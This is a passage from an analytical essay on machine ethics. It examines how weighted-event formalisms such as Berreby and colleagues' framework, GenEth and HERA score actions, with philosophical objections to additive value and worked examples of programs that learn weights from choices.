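But the total also depends on how many patients there are. Suppose the doctor gives Beta to 20 more people and it has no effect on any of them. Beta's helpfulness total stays at 5, but its right-to-life total rises from 50 to 70, which puts it ahead of Alpha, even though Beta still kills 25 people and Alpha only 20.

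A programmer could prevent this by counting only violations of the right. The totals would then be −20, −25 and −30, the same ranking as before, and nobody could improve a treatment's score by giving it to more people. But this would mean giving up the idea that respecting a right adds to the Good, which was the reason for the original rule.

Berreby and colleagues also allow a model to combine values and rights. If helpfulness and the right to life both have a weight of 1, Alpha and Beta score 55 each and Gamma scores 60. Gamma ranks first overall despite ranking last on the right to life, because the treatments differ more on helpfulness.

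### Where the zero is

Suppose one option causes two events worth 3 each and another causes a single event worth 5. The first option scores higher, by 6 to 5. If the modeller subtracts 2 from every weight, the events stay in the same order and the same distance apart, but the first option now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 3. Doubling every original weight would keep the first option ahead, by 12 to 10.

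Comparing sums of values requires a ratio scale, on which the unit is arbitrary but the zero is not, as Brown (2020) explains in *The Significance of Value Additivity*. Length has such a scale, so a table twice as long as another in centimetres is also twice as long in inches. Celsius is not a ratio scale, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. Brown concedes that it may be controversial whether value has a ratio scale.

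The choice of zero point matters less when all options affect the same number of people, as in the original doctor's case. If a cured patient counted for 2, an unchanged one for 1 and a dead one for 0, all three helpfulness totals would rise by 100, to 95, 105 and 120, without changing the ranking. But a theory of the Right that forbids any action with a negative total would forbid Alpha on the old scale and permit it on the new one.

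When the framework scores events by values, zero is the obvious score for an event that displays neither the value nor its opposite. It has no obvious use for zero when scoring by rights, because it treats every event involving people as good or bad, so the 20 extra patients could raise Beta's score.

Berreby and colleagues leave the scale open and suggest that modality weights could come from preferences, with the preferred modality getting the larger number. However, the order of the modalities is not enough to determine the sums. Suppose the right to life matters more than honesty, and the doctor has to choose between an action that leads to one death and another that requires lying to two people. With weights of 3 for life and 2 for honesty, the lies are worse, by 4 to 3. Raising the weight for life to 10 keeps the same order but makes the death worse, by 10 to 4.

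### Counting the same harm twice

A sum also depends on how the modeller divides the world into events. Suppose Beta kills 25 patients by causing heart failure, and the programmer lists both the heart failure and the death as the opposite of helpful. The program then counts each death twice, and Beta's helpfulness total falls from 5 to −20, below Alpha's, although only the level of detail in Beta's description has changed.

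In *A Holist Balance Scale*, Tucker (2022) points out that ordinary weight has the same problem. The total weight of a phone and its processor is not the sum of their weights, because the phone's weight already includes the processor's. Tucker defends adding up the reasons for an action only when none of them is redundant in this way.

Applying this advice to events takes judgement. The causal trace links the heart failure to the death, but it also links the deaths under Gamma to the transplant cures, which are clearly separate and should both count. Even the heart failure may deserve some weight of its own if it was painful, and the modeller has to decide how much of its badness is not already counted in the death. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had a related difficulty learning weights from drivers' route choices in a simulation based on Shanghai's roads. The values were correlated, which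 made it harder to learn how much each one mattered.

The printed rules of the 2017 framework can also count two events as one. When an action causes an event, the program records the time of the action but not the time of the event, so if an action causes the same event twice, there is only one record. The doctor's program names a cure by the number of patients and the treatment group, so Gamma's 20 cures by the drug and 30 by transplant have different names and both count. If the drug had cured 30 patients directly, both events would have been named "30 patients in the Gamma group recover", and the program would have counted 30 cures instead of 60.

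### When an event affects two groups

Another problem is that the weighting rule multiplies the number of people affected by a group's weight without checking that those people belong to the group.

Suppose a gas leak injures three children and five adults, in a model where children have a weight of 2 and adults a weight of 1. With a modality weight of 1, the harm should be 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11. The rule as printed multiplies every head count by every group weight, which gives 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 24. Entering a single total of eight people gives the same result, 8 × 2 + 8 × 1 = 24.

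The program can also undercount harm, because a solver keeps only one copy of each conclusion. If the leak injures four children and four adults, and each person has a weight of 1, the program derives "harm of 4" twice, stores it once, and reports a total of 4 instead of 8.

Even the doctor's program has this mismatch. It gives every event a weight for all three treatment groups, including the two that the event doesn't affect. The totals are correct only because all these weights are 1, so the three products are identical and the solver merges them. If the doctor raised the Gamma group's weight to 2, curing 15 patients in the Alpha group would count as 15 + 30 = 45.

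The repair is simple. The programmer has to record the group, `G`, together with the head count, `X`:

```
bad(E,X,G,M) :- effect(E,involves(X,G)),
                effect(E,neg(displays(M))), value(M).
weightedBad(E,G,X*N1*N2,M) :- bad(E,X,G,M),
                t_Weight(E,G,N1), m_Weight(M,N2).
```

Here `N1` is the group's weight and `N2` is the modality's. With the same change to the rules for good events, rights and totals, the first gas leak scores 11 and the second scores 8.

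### Kagan's objection to adding

A deeper objection, which applies even if the counting is correct, is that adding the weights assumes each event contributes the same amount whatever else happens. In ethics this is often doubtful.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes how the issue arose in a debate about killing and letting die. The philosopher James Rachels compared two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

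Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects that a factor may make no difference in one pair of cases and a large difference in another. Someone else could produce a pair that, like Rachels's, differs only in whether the agent kills or lets die, but in which killing seems much worse. If one pair were enough to settle the matter, the two pairs together would prove a contradiction. Rachels's conclusion follows only if the moral status of an act is the sum of separate contributions from each factor, and Kagan asks why the factors should combine by addition and not, say, by multiplication.

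Kagan questions adding up the factors that bear on an act, such as whether it is a killing, not adding up the values of events. His question still applies to the 2017 formula, which multiplies within an event and adds between events, so only aspects of the same event can interact. Berreby and colleagues call their method only one of many possible ways to assign weights, and they give no argument for limiting interaction to single events.

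Brown discusses an example, inspired by Kant, in which values interact. In this example, it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy than happy. No fixed weight for "this person becomes happy" fits both cases, because the weight would have to be positive for the virtuous person and negative for the vicious one.

In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling proves that sometimes no choice of numbers can solve the problem. One of his examples is about whether to go for a run. Heat alone is a reason to stay at home, and so is rain alone, but rain makes heat more bearable, so running is fine with both or neither. Let h and r be the weights of heat and rain, and let each factor count as +1 when present and −1 when absent. Running must score below zero with heat alone, so h − r < 0, and with rain alone, so r − h < 0. Adding the two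 inequalities gives 0 < 0, which is impossible.

Keeling doesn't think such examples refute addition, because a defender of addition can say that the weights are on the wrong events. He imagines a bomb that destroys all life on Earth if two switches, one in London and one in Chicago, are in opposite positions. Two villains each plan to flip one of the switches. No pair of weights for "the London villain succeeds" and "the Chicago villain succeeds" gives the right answer in every case, because the bomb goes off if exactly one of them succeeds. A single weight on the explosion does, and the explosion is what matters.

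This is a strong reply for the systems described here, because they already work that way. The programmer would make the explosion an automatic event with the switch positions as preconditions, give it a weight, and let the solver derive when it happens. Many apparent failures of addition are interactions between causes, which the action model handles before any weights are added.

The example of the vicious person is harder, since the interaction there is between values. A programmer could still add an automatic event called "undeserved reward", with a large negative weight, that occurs when a vicious person becomes happy. But somebody has to think of every such combination in advance, and ten features of a situation have 1,013 combinations of two or more.

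### Two ways to defend addition

Brown argues that Kagan's objection succeeds only against a naive form of addition, which ignores overlap between the parts. Once the parts don't overlap, any assignment of values to complete situations can take the form of a sum. Suppose the four situations in the Kantian example have these values:

| Situation | Value |
|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 |
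| Vicious and unhappy | 2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 |

Brown's method defines one part for each situation, which is the statement that the situation does not obtain. Each situation contains the three parts that rule out the other three situations. Solving the resulting equations gives −2 for "not virtuous and happy", 0 for "not virtuous and unhappy", 2 for "not vicious and unhappy" and 4 for "not vicious and happy". The value of being virtuous and happy is then 0 + 2 + 4 = 6, and the sums for the other three situations also match their values.

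This proves that a sum can represent the Kantian view, but it doesn't help anyone build a machine. The method calculates the values of the parts from the values of the complete situations, so the programmer must make every moral judgement before the program runs. Brown himself finds it very implausible that the values of such parts explain the values of the wholes.

Brown's defence of additivity also seems not to extend to events. He thinks additivity is harmless when the parts cannot exist on their own, as with "not virtuous and happy", which is only ever true because some more specific situation obtains. But he considers it a significant and implausible claim about things whose parts can exist separately. For instance, the contrast between the two halves of a painting may make it good even if neither half has any merit by itself. A cure and a death can each happen without the other, so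 they are more like the halves of the painting than the parts in Brown's method.

Tucker's more useful answer is to let the context determine the weights before adding them. In his example, benefiting Bert alone or Ernie alone has a weight of 10, but benefiting both has a weight of 18 rather than 20, because each benefit matters less when more people receive one. Addition still gives the correct total if the context first reduces each benefit to 9 when both men receive one.

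The 2017 framework could accommodate this fairly easily. It already lets a group's weight differ from one event to another, and Berreby and colleagues suggest going further, for example by giving autonomy more weight for adults and safety more weight for children. Default reasoning also suits the task. One rule could give a promise a standard weight, and another could cancel that weight if someone forced the person to make the promise, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*.

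Tucker's answer makes the claim that weights add up less informative. If context may change the weights in any way, no example can refute that claim, and all the moral judgments are in the rules that adjust the weights. Tucker proposes to find the standard weights by working backwards from actions we already know to be permissible. He compares this to ordinary scientific method, and the comparison is fair as long as the weights then give sensible results in new cases. But it means we must give the program verdicts on some actions before it can produce verdicts on others.

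An example from the philosopher Frances Kamm, discussed in *Weighing Reasons*, shows a limit that better weights would not remove. You have promised to meet a friend at a café. On the way, you see a child in a burning building, whom you could save only by suffering severe burns. The entry assigns illustrative weights of 100 to the child's life, 25 to your promise and 500 to avoiding the burns. In a weighted-event model, saving the child scores 100 − 500 = −400, keeping the promise scores 25 and standing by to watch scores 0. The model correctly ranks keeping the promise above standing by, but it ranks the rescue last, although most people would think it heroic. Your burns may excuse you from saving the child, but they don't make it wrong to do so, and a single number for each event cannot represent that difference.

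### Values without a common measure

Anyone who assigns weights to events also assumes that any two events can be compared, since two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Some philosophers think values can't always be compared this way because they are sometimes incommensurable, meaning that they "lack a common measure" (Chang, 2013, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either, because then a slightly higher salary would make the legal career better, and it doesn't. Ruth Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. No assignment of weights fits these judgments, because if neither career weighs more, their weights are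 equal, and any increase in one must make it heavier.

The entry also mentions James Griffin's idea of trumping, where any amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. A weighted sum over people can't represent this either. If a death has a weight of −1,000 and an insult a weight of −1, then insulting 1,001 people is worse than killing one. Giving death a more negative weight only increases the number of insults needed to outweigh it.

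Philosophers disagree about what the small-improvement argument proves. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) concludes that two things can be comparable without one being better or the two being equal, because they stand in a fourth relation, being "on a par". John Broome thinks that "better" is vague, like "bald", and that it may be indeterminate which career is better. Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl hold that everything is comparable. On that view, we may just be bad at comparing very different things, and a program with precise weights would have the right structure even if its numbers were wrong.

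A programmer doesn't have to settle this debate, because a model can use a range of weights instead of a single set. Suppose the doctor gives the right to life a weight of 10 and is willing to give helpfulness anything from 5 to 9. The totals at the two ends of the range are:

| Treatment | Helpfulness weighs 5 | Helpfulness weighs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 575 | 555 |
| Beta | 525 | 545 |
| Gamma | 500 | 580 |

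If one treatment is better than another only when it scores higher throughout the range, then Alpha is better than Beta, but neither Alpha nor Gamma is better than the other. This would still be true if Alpha were slightly improved by curing one of the patients it now leaves unchanged. It would then score 580 and 564, which is better than before throughout the range but still below Gamma at one end. The model therefore reproduces the pattern in Raz's example using ordinary sums. Broome could read the range as the different ways of making a vague word precise, and Chang could read it as a description of parity.

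The doctor still has to choose. One rule, which the economist Amartya Sen calls maximisation, permits any alternative that is not worse than another. It would permit Alpha and Gamma and exclude Beta. The rule works well for a single decision but can go wrong over a series of them. Someone who may choose freely between law and music could leave a good musical career for a legal one, and then leave that for a musical career worse than the first. Each step is permissible, but the person ends up worse off than at the start. Broome replies that choosing law over the good musical career commits you to preferring law to any worse musical career, unless you repudiate your earlier choice. A machine applying this would need a record of its past decisions and the options it rejected, which a program that assesses each situation from scratch does not have.

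## Where the weights come from

In most of the examples so far, the people who wrote the program also chose the numbers. For the trolley problem, Lindner and colleagues counted deaths. One death has a weight of −1 and five deaths have −5, while preventing them has +1 or +5. Another of their examples has nothing to count. A care robot gets the elderly Mr Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard unless he does. They give his false belief a weight of −1, good health +5 and poor health −5, so lying scores −1 + 5 = 4 and honesty scores −5.

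The lie would still score higher if the false belief weighed −9, but not if it weighed −11. Anyone who finds the lie only mildly bad can accept the ranking without choosing an exact number. But someone who thinks it is very wrong to deceive a vulnerable man has no way to tell whether that means −9 or −11.

Other formalisms also need someone to supply the initial weights. In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) start with weights on arguments and automatically derive from them how strongly one argument attacks another.

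### Principles learned from verdicts

People can agree on which of two actions is better without agreeing on any numbers. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson built several systems on this idea, including MedEthEx and GenEth (2014), which can work in any domain. According to the website Machine Ethics, the researchers find cases where people generally agree on the better action, identify the features and duties that matter in them, derive a principle that balances the duties when they conflict, and build that principle into a machine.

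In GenEth, each action has a whole-number score for each duty, which is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. Suppose a patient refuses to take a drug and a care robot has to decide whether to notify a supervisor. The numbers in this made-up example are the scores for notifying minus the scores for not notifying:

| What the drug does | Preventing harm | Providing benefit | Respecting autonomy | Ethicists' verdict |
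|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the patient more comfortable | 0 | 2 | −2 | Don't notify |
| Prevents a serious illness | 4 | 4 | −2 | Notify |

The program uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples, to search for a rule that matches the verdicts. "Notify if the difference for harm is at least 1" and "notify if the difference for benefit is at least 3" both fit the two cases. The rules give different results for a drug that prevents no harm but provides a large benefit, so an ethicist would have to judge a case like that to settle which rule is right.

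Unlike a weighted sum, a threshold rule can represent Griffin's trumping. Under the first rule, any difference in harm outweighs any amount of benefit.

The method needs few examples. Anderson, Anderson and Armen tested MedEthEx on a type of dilemma with 18 possible combinations of three duties, and four training cases produced a principle that covered the rest. In a later test of GenEth, ethicists agreed with the system's judgement on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. But people still chose the duties and scored every action. If two ethicists disagree about whether notifying violates the patient's autonomy slightly or severely, the program can't resolve the disagreement, because the score is one of its inputs. Because the method starts from agreed cases, it is least useful for the cases where people most want help.

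A system can also learn something from its trainer's verdicts that the trainer doesn't believe. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, describe a customer-service chatbot that learns which answers are unethical. Its first example is an unsupported claim that a product is a healthy way to lose weight, from which it learns the rule that every answer is unethical. A second example, in which an answer has supporting evidence, narrows the rule to answers without evidence. Later, the trainer marks as acceptable an answer that exploits the customer's emotions but spreads no false belief. The revised rules prohibit spreading false beliefs but not exploiting emotions, although Dyoub and colleagues call it unethical to manipulate customers by making them afraid or sad.

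The verdicts can also come from the public instead of experts. In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, Awad, Anderson and colleagues propose showing people short stories in which values conflict and using machine learning to extract principles from their answers. This avoids having to decide which ethicists to trust, but raises the question of whether most people are right.

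### Weights inferred from choices

A third approach is to infer the weights from people's choices, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do. Their weighted sum for an option e is:

V(e) = w₁A₁(e) + w₂A₂(e) + … + wₘAₘ(e)

Here Aᵢ(e) is how well the option does on value i, and wᵢ is how much the person cares about that value. They illustrate the formula with a driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability:

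| Route | Efficiency (minus travel time) | Sustainability (minus fuel cost) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 |

The driver takes the motorway, although it is slower and speed matters more to this driver. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such results depend on the units of measurement. If the modeller converts the travel times from hours to minutes, the city route scores −218 and the motorway −253.2, so the driver should now go through the city. Calling speed "twice as important" as fuel therefore means nothing until someone specifies how many minutes are worth how much fuel.

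Their program first learns what each value means from pairs of action sequences, each pair labelled with a number showing how much better one sequence does than the other on that value. It then learns the weights from an agent's behaviour by searching for weights that would make that behaviour optimal, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning.

They tested the program on simulated agents whose true weights they knew. In one simulation, firefighters balance professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives no matter what). For a firefighter with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the program found 0.401 and 0.601. It did worse in the Shanghai road simulation, where driving on the fastest roads also tended to use less fuel. One driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the program found 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447.

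These wrong weights produced the same routes as the right ones, so the mistake does no harm on those roads. On a network where the fast routes burned more fuel, the program could waste the time of a driver who doesn't care about fuel. The experiments also can't show that real people choose by weighted sums, because the researchers programmed the simulated agents to choose that way.

### What 388 train passengers cared about

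Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, used real choices. Each of 388 travellers in Switzerland had chosen between two train routes nine times. The researchers assumed that three values guided these choices: saving time, saving money and comfort. A single set of weights for everybody matched 80.7% of each traveller's choices on average. With three groups, the figure rose to 84.5%:

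| Average number of travellers | Time | Cost | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 |

The large weight for comfort may be misleading. The researchers defined one route as more comfortable than another if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In 28% of cases, neither route was better on both counts, and the program could rank either one as more comfortable. The version with a single group put 99% of the weight on comfort, and the researchers suspect that this freedom contributed to the result. If so, the weight for comfort partly reflects other factors that explain the choices.

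The researchers also trained a model without requiring its scores to follow the definitions of the three values. It matched 96.4% of choices, but its scores no longer corresponded to time, cost or comfort. Some of the improvement may be overfitting, since a less constrained model can also fit noise. Still, the researchers conclude that a linear weighting of simple values can't fully explain the travellers' preferences. The weighted sum is easier to understand partly because it leaves out some of what shapes those preferences.

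It is also unclear whether the weights describe anyone's values. In the group that cared most about time, 23% were travelling on business, compared with 9% of all travellers. The group that cared most about cost had about twice the usual share of shoppers and lower incomes than average. The same person may take a fast train when an employer pays and a cheaper one on a personal trip, without any change in values.

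An example in the paper's supplement shows why Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the weights and the meanings of the values together. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, and the options have these scores on two values:

| Option | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If options A, B and C score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3) on two values, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which fits people who prefer A to B and B to C. If C's second score is 0.7 instead, C is still between A and B on both values, but no weights fit those preferences. Preferring A to B requires w₁ > w₂, while preferring B to C requires w₂ > 0.3w₁ + 0.7w₂, which means w₂ > w₁. So a program given only people's rankings of the options on each value could choose scores for which no weights reproduce their overall preferences.

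*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to sequences of decisions. Agents continue to compare new sequences while the program learns. The researchers tested it on 28 simulated agents who weighed how quickly a car reached its destination against safety and comfort. It predicted 90.8% of the agents' preferences, compared with 77.1% for the earlier method, which collects no further comparisons. The program sorted the agents' 14 different sets of weights into only four to six groups, which makes the result easier to read but hides some of the disagreement.

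### Learning whether deaths are good

HERA's designers also let a robot start out uncertain about weights. Their example is Stuart Armstrong's "cake or death" problem, in which a robot doesn't know whether it should bake people a cake or kill three of them. Lindner and colleagues give the robot four causal agency models, in which each action has the same effects but the effects have different weights. A cake has a weight of +1 or −1, and the three deaths have a weight of +3 or −3. The robot begins by giving each model a probability of 0.25.

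The robot then observes people praising or sanctioning things. Lindner and colleagues assume that the probability of praise is 0.8 if the thing is good and 0.2 if it isn't, and the reverse for sanctions. After each observation, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each model. It multiplies that probability by the probability of the observation under the model, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

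| | Both bad | Only cake good | Only deaths good | Both good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After praise for a cake | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| After a sanction for deaths | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

For example, praise for a cake multiplies the first model's probability by 0.2, giving 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and the second model's by 0.8, giving 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The products for all four models add up to 0.5, so dividing by 0.5 gives updated probabilities of 0.10 for the first model and 0.40 for the second.

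Lindner and colleagues calculate how confident the robot should be that an action is permissible by adding up the probabilities of the models in which it is. If only the action with the highest total weight is permissible, baking is permissible whenever deaths are bad, even if cakes are bad too, because −1 is higher than −3. The robot's confidence that baking is permissible then stays at 0.5 after the praise for the cake and rises to 0.8 only after the sanction for deaths. Under HERA's version of the doctrine of double effect, which doesn't compare baking with killing, the praise alone raises it to 0.8. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing whether people with these moral views also differ in how much they learn from such praise.

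After both observations, the robot still assigns a probability of 0.2 that killing is permissible under the first rule. Bringing this below 1% takes four sanctions in total, and each time somebody praises a killing, it cancels one sanction. The update treats approval as evidence of goodness regardless of who approves, so a robot surrounded by people who praise murder would learn to value it. The robot also learns only whether cakes and deaths are good, not how good. The researchers fixed the sizes at 1 and 3, so no amount of evidence could teach it that three deaths are a thousand times worse than a bad cake.

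### Combining different people's weights

A public authority, unlike a single driver, has to combine many people's weights. Suppose three people give safety weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The number with the smallest total distance from these is 0.2, which is close to the first two weights but far from the third. Minimising the largest distance instead gives 0.5, a weight that none of the three people gave.

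An earlier method by Roger Lera-Leri and colleagues, who call these two approaches utilitarian and egalitarian, lets the user choose either one or something in between. It always returns one answer for the whole population. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) objects that a single consensus may represent nobody, and forms several groups instead.

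In this method, each person starts with their own weights, judgements of how well each option serves each value, and limits on how far they will compromise. At every step, the program moves each person's position towards those of similar people and pulls it back towards where it began, more strongly for values the person cares about more. If two people's positions are too far apart for either one's limits, the program cuts the link between them. Those who remain connected end up with a shared position.

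The researchers applied this to 876 people who had taken part in an energy policy consultation in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. With the tightest limits, the program found 45 groups, many with only one person. Looser limits produced eight groups, then three, then one. The researchers thought eight was the best compromise. One of the eight groups ranked the option of becoming the sustainable energy provider for the Netherlands first out of six, and another ranked it last.

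A municipality can't both pursue that policy and reject it, so somebody still has to decide between the groups. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest different policies for different areas, which would help only if people who agree live near each other. The researchers also calculated the limits from the distances between participants' positions, not from participants' statements about how far they would compromise, so nobody actually made the "agreements".

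In a second test, the researchers grouped 36 countries by their attitudes to religion, divorce and same-sex parents. A country's weight for religiosity was the percentage of its respondents who considered religion important in their lives. This weight measures how many people hold the value rather than how strongly they hold it, so a country where 60% consider religion important gets a weight of 0.6 even if nobody there cares about religion to that degree.

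Even a real agreement on weights would leave out anyone who took no part in it, such as young children and future generations. It could also be mistaken. If everyone in a town agreed to give a neighbouring town's drinking water no weight, there would be no differences to aggregate, but the neighbours would still have grounds for complaint.

### Should some people count for more?

The group weights in the 2017 framework of Berreby and colleagues can make saving children count for more than saving adults. In the same year, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry rejected this idea for automated driving. Under its ninth rule, cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. The rule also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to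 reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

In the formula, the commission would give everyone the same group weight but let the number of people matter to some extent. This can seem inconsistent with its opposition to offsetting victims, since saving five people at the cost of one looks like offsetting. The commission's answer depends on when the choice is made. Before anyone knows who will be in which accident, programming cars to injure fewer people can lower the risk for every road user, whereas favouring children lowers their risk by raising it for adults.

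A defender of higher weights for children can reply that every adult was once a child. If the policy lasted long enough, everyone would get extra protection when young and give it up later, and fewer people would die young. This is a good argument about age, but it doesn't extend to sex or disability. It also doesn't apply to people who are already old when the policy begins, because they would be less protected without ever having had the extra protection as children.

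Lawmakers have followed the commission. A 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act requires autonomous vehicles to give protecting human life the highest priority, and forbids them to weigh lives by personal features when they can't avoid endangering someone. A 2022 European Union regulation on fully automated vehicles contains a similar ban. These rules limit how manufacturers can use learned weights. Many respondents to the Moral Machine, an online survey about unavoidable crashes, preferred to spare the young, so a car that learned its weights from their answers would probably break German law.

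Giving everybody the same group weight doesn't remove the problem, because personal features also affect how badly a collision injures someone. An elderly pedestrian is more likely to die than a young adult hit at the same speed. A program that minimises expected deaths will therefore tend to steer away from the older person, even if all its group weights are 1. The programmer must either exclude accurate information about who is likely to die or argue that using frailty to predict harm doesn't count as distinguishing between people by their physical constitution.

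## Rules that judge actions by weighted consequences

Once every event has a weight, a program still needs a theory of the Right to turn the weights into verdicts. Berreby and colleagues wrote five that look only at consequences. With shorter names than the original, and without the code that keeps track of simulations and times, they look like this:

```
imp(pureBad,A)  :- badCons(A), not goodCons(A).
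imp(leastBad,A) :- worst(A,N), worst(B,M), N < M.
imp(benCosts,A) :- total(A,N), N < 0.
imp(actUti,A)   :- total(A,N), total(B,M), N < M.
imp(ruleUti,A)  :- instance(A,R), ruleTotal(R,N), N < 0.
per(P,A)        :- act(A), principle(P), not imp(P,A).
```

Here `A` and `B` are actions, `N` and `M` are numbers, `R` is a moral rule and `P` is one of the five principles. In words, an action is impermissible:

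- under `pureBad`, if it has at least one bad consequence and no good ones
- under `leastBad`, if its worst consequence is worse than the worst consequence of some other action
- under `benCosts`, which compares benefits with costs, if its total weight is negative
- under `actUti`, or act utilitarianism, if some other action has a higher total
- under `ruleUti`, or rule utilitarianism, if it falls under a moral rule whose instances have a negative total

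The last line of the program makes every other action permissible. HERA's utilitarian principle is the same as `actUti`, except that its totals also include weights for things that don't happen, such as a death the agent prevents.

### The doctor's verdicts

Berreby and colleagues ran all five on the doctor's three treatments, first scoring events by helpfulness and then by the right to life. These treatments came out as permissible:

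| Principle | By helpfulness | By the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful acts | All three | All three |
| Least bad worst consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits against costs | Beta and Gamma | All three |
| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | All three | All three |

All three treatments pass the first test because each cures somebody. The test is very weak, since a drug that cured one patient and killed 99 would also pass. Berreby and colleagues suggest using the test to supplement other theories.

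The worst consequences of the treatments are 20, 25 and 30 deaths, weighted −20, −25 and −30 under either modality, so only Alpha passes the second test. Berreby and colleagues think this principle is most relevant under uncertainty, when an agent might assume that whatever it does will turn out as badly as possible. But all the consequences of the doctor's treatments, good and bad, are certain, so it is hard to see why only the worst should matter. The verdict also depends on the programmer's decision to treat 30 deaths as one event. If each death were a separate event with a weight of −1, the three treatments would have equally bad worst consequences, and all would be permissible.

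When events are weighted by helpfulness, the totals are −5 for Alpha, 5 for Beta and 20 for Gamma. Comparing benefits with harms rules out Alpha because its total is negative, and act utilitarianism permits only Gamma because its total is the highest. When events are weighted by the right to life, the totals are 60 for Alpha, 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma. All three then pass the comparison of benefits with harms, and Alpha has the highest total.

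Act utilitarianism switches from Gamma to Alpha when the doctor changes theories of the Good, although its code is the same in both runs. It maximises whatever the doctor's theory measures. In groups of equal size, the treatment that kills the fewest people has the highest right-to-life total.

Under rule utilitarianism, the doctor considers all three treatments instances of one rule, "give uncertain cures". The rule's total is −5 + 5 + 20 = 20 for helpfulness and 60 + 50 + 40 = 150 for the right to life. Neither total is negative, so every treatment is permissible, including Alpha, which kills more people than it cures.

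Counting only violations of the right to life would change most of the right-hand column. Every total would be negative and no treatment would have good consequences, so three of the five principles would forbid them all. The other two would still permit only Alpha.

The doctor also cannot choose to give no treatment. If the programmer added that option with no events, its total would be 0, and act utilitarianism would forbid it by the right to life because Alpha scores 60. The program would require the doctor to give a drug that kills 20 people rather than leave everyone alone. The least-bad principle would still permit Alpha, because an option with no consequences has no worst consequence to compare with Alpha's 20 deaths. Both problems disappear if the programmer gives the no-treatment option an event in which 100 patients stay as they were. That event scores 100 by the right to life and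 makes Alpha impermissible under both principles.

### Comparing options or judging them alone

Berreby and colleagues distinguish relative theories, which compare an action with the alternatives, from independent theories, which judge each action by itself. An independent theory can permit any number of actions, including none. If the doctor had only Alpha and another drug with a helpfulness total of −10, weighing each drug's benefits against its harms would forbid both, while act utilitarianism, a relative theory, would permit Alpha as the better of the two.

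Berreby and colleagues describe relative theories as permitting exactly one action, but their code allows ties. If two treatments each scored 20 and nothing scored higher, both would be permissible under act utilitarianism.

They also classify rule utilitarianism as relative. In philosophy, a rule utilitarian works out which moral rules would have the best consequences if everyone, or nearly everyone, followed them, and then judges actions by those rules. Stealing may be wrong even when it would feed a starving child, because "do not steal" is a good rule to have. The program instead adds up the weights of the actions on the programmer's list that fall under a rule and checks whether the sum is negative, without comparing that rule with others.

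This is a poor substitute for asking what would happen if everyone followed the rule. Each listed action counts once, however often people would perform it. If hospitals gave Alpha a thousand times for every time they gave Gamma, "give uncertain cures" would do far more harm than good, but its total would still be 20. The verdict also depends on how the programmer groups the actions. If Alpha had its own rule, that rule would score −5 and Alpha would be impermissible. Giving every action its own rule would turn rule utilitarianism into the comparison of benefits with harms.

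### An error in the rule-utilitarian program

The printed program for rule utilitarianism also adds incorrectly. With shorter names again, these are the two lines that compute a rule's total:

```
entry(R,N)     :- instance(A,R), total(A,N).
ruleTotal(R,N) :- rule(R), number(N), N = #sum[entry(R,M)=M].
```

The first line records that some instance of the rule has weight `N`, but not which action has that weight. Two actions with the same weight therefore produce only one record, as equal harms did in the gas-leak example.

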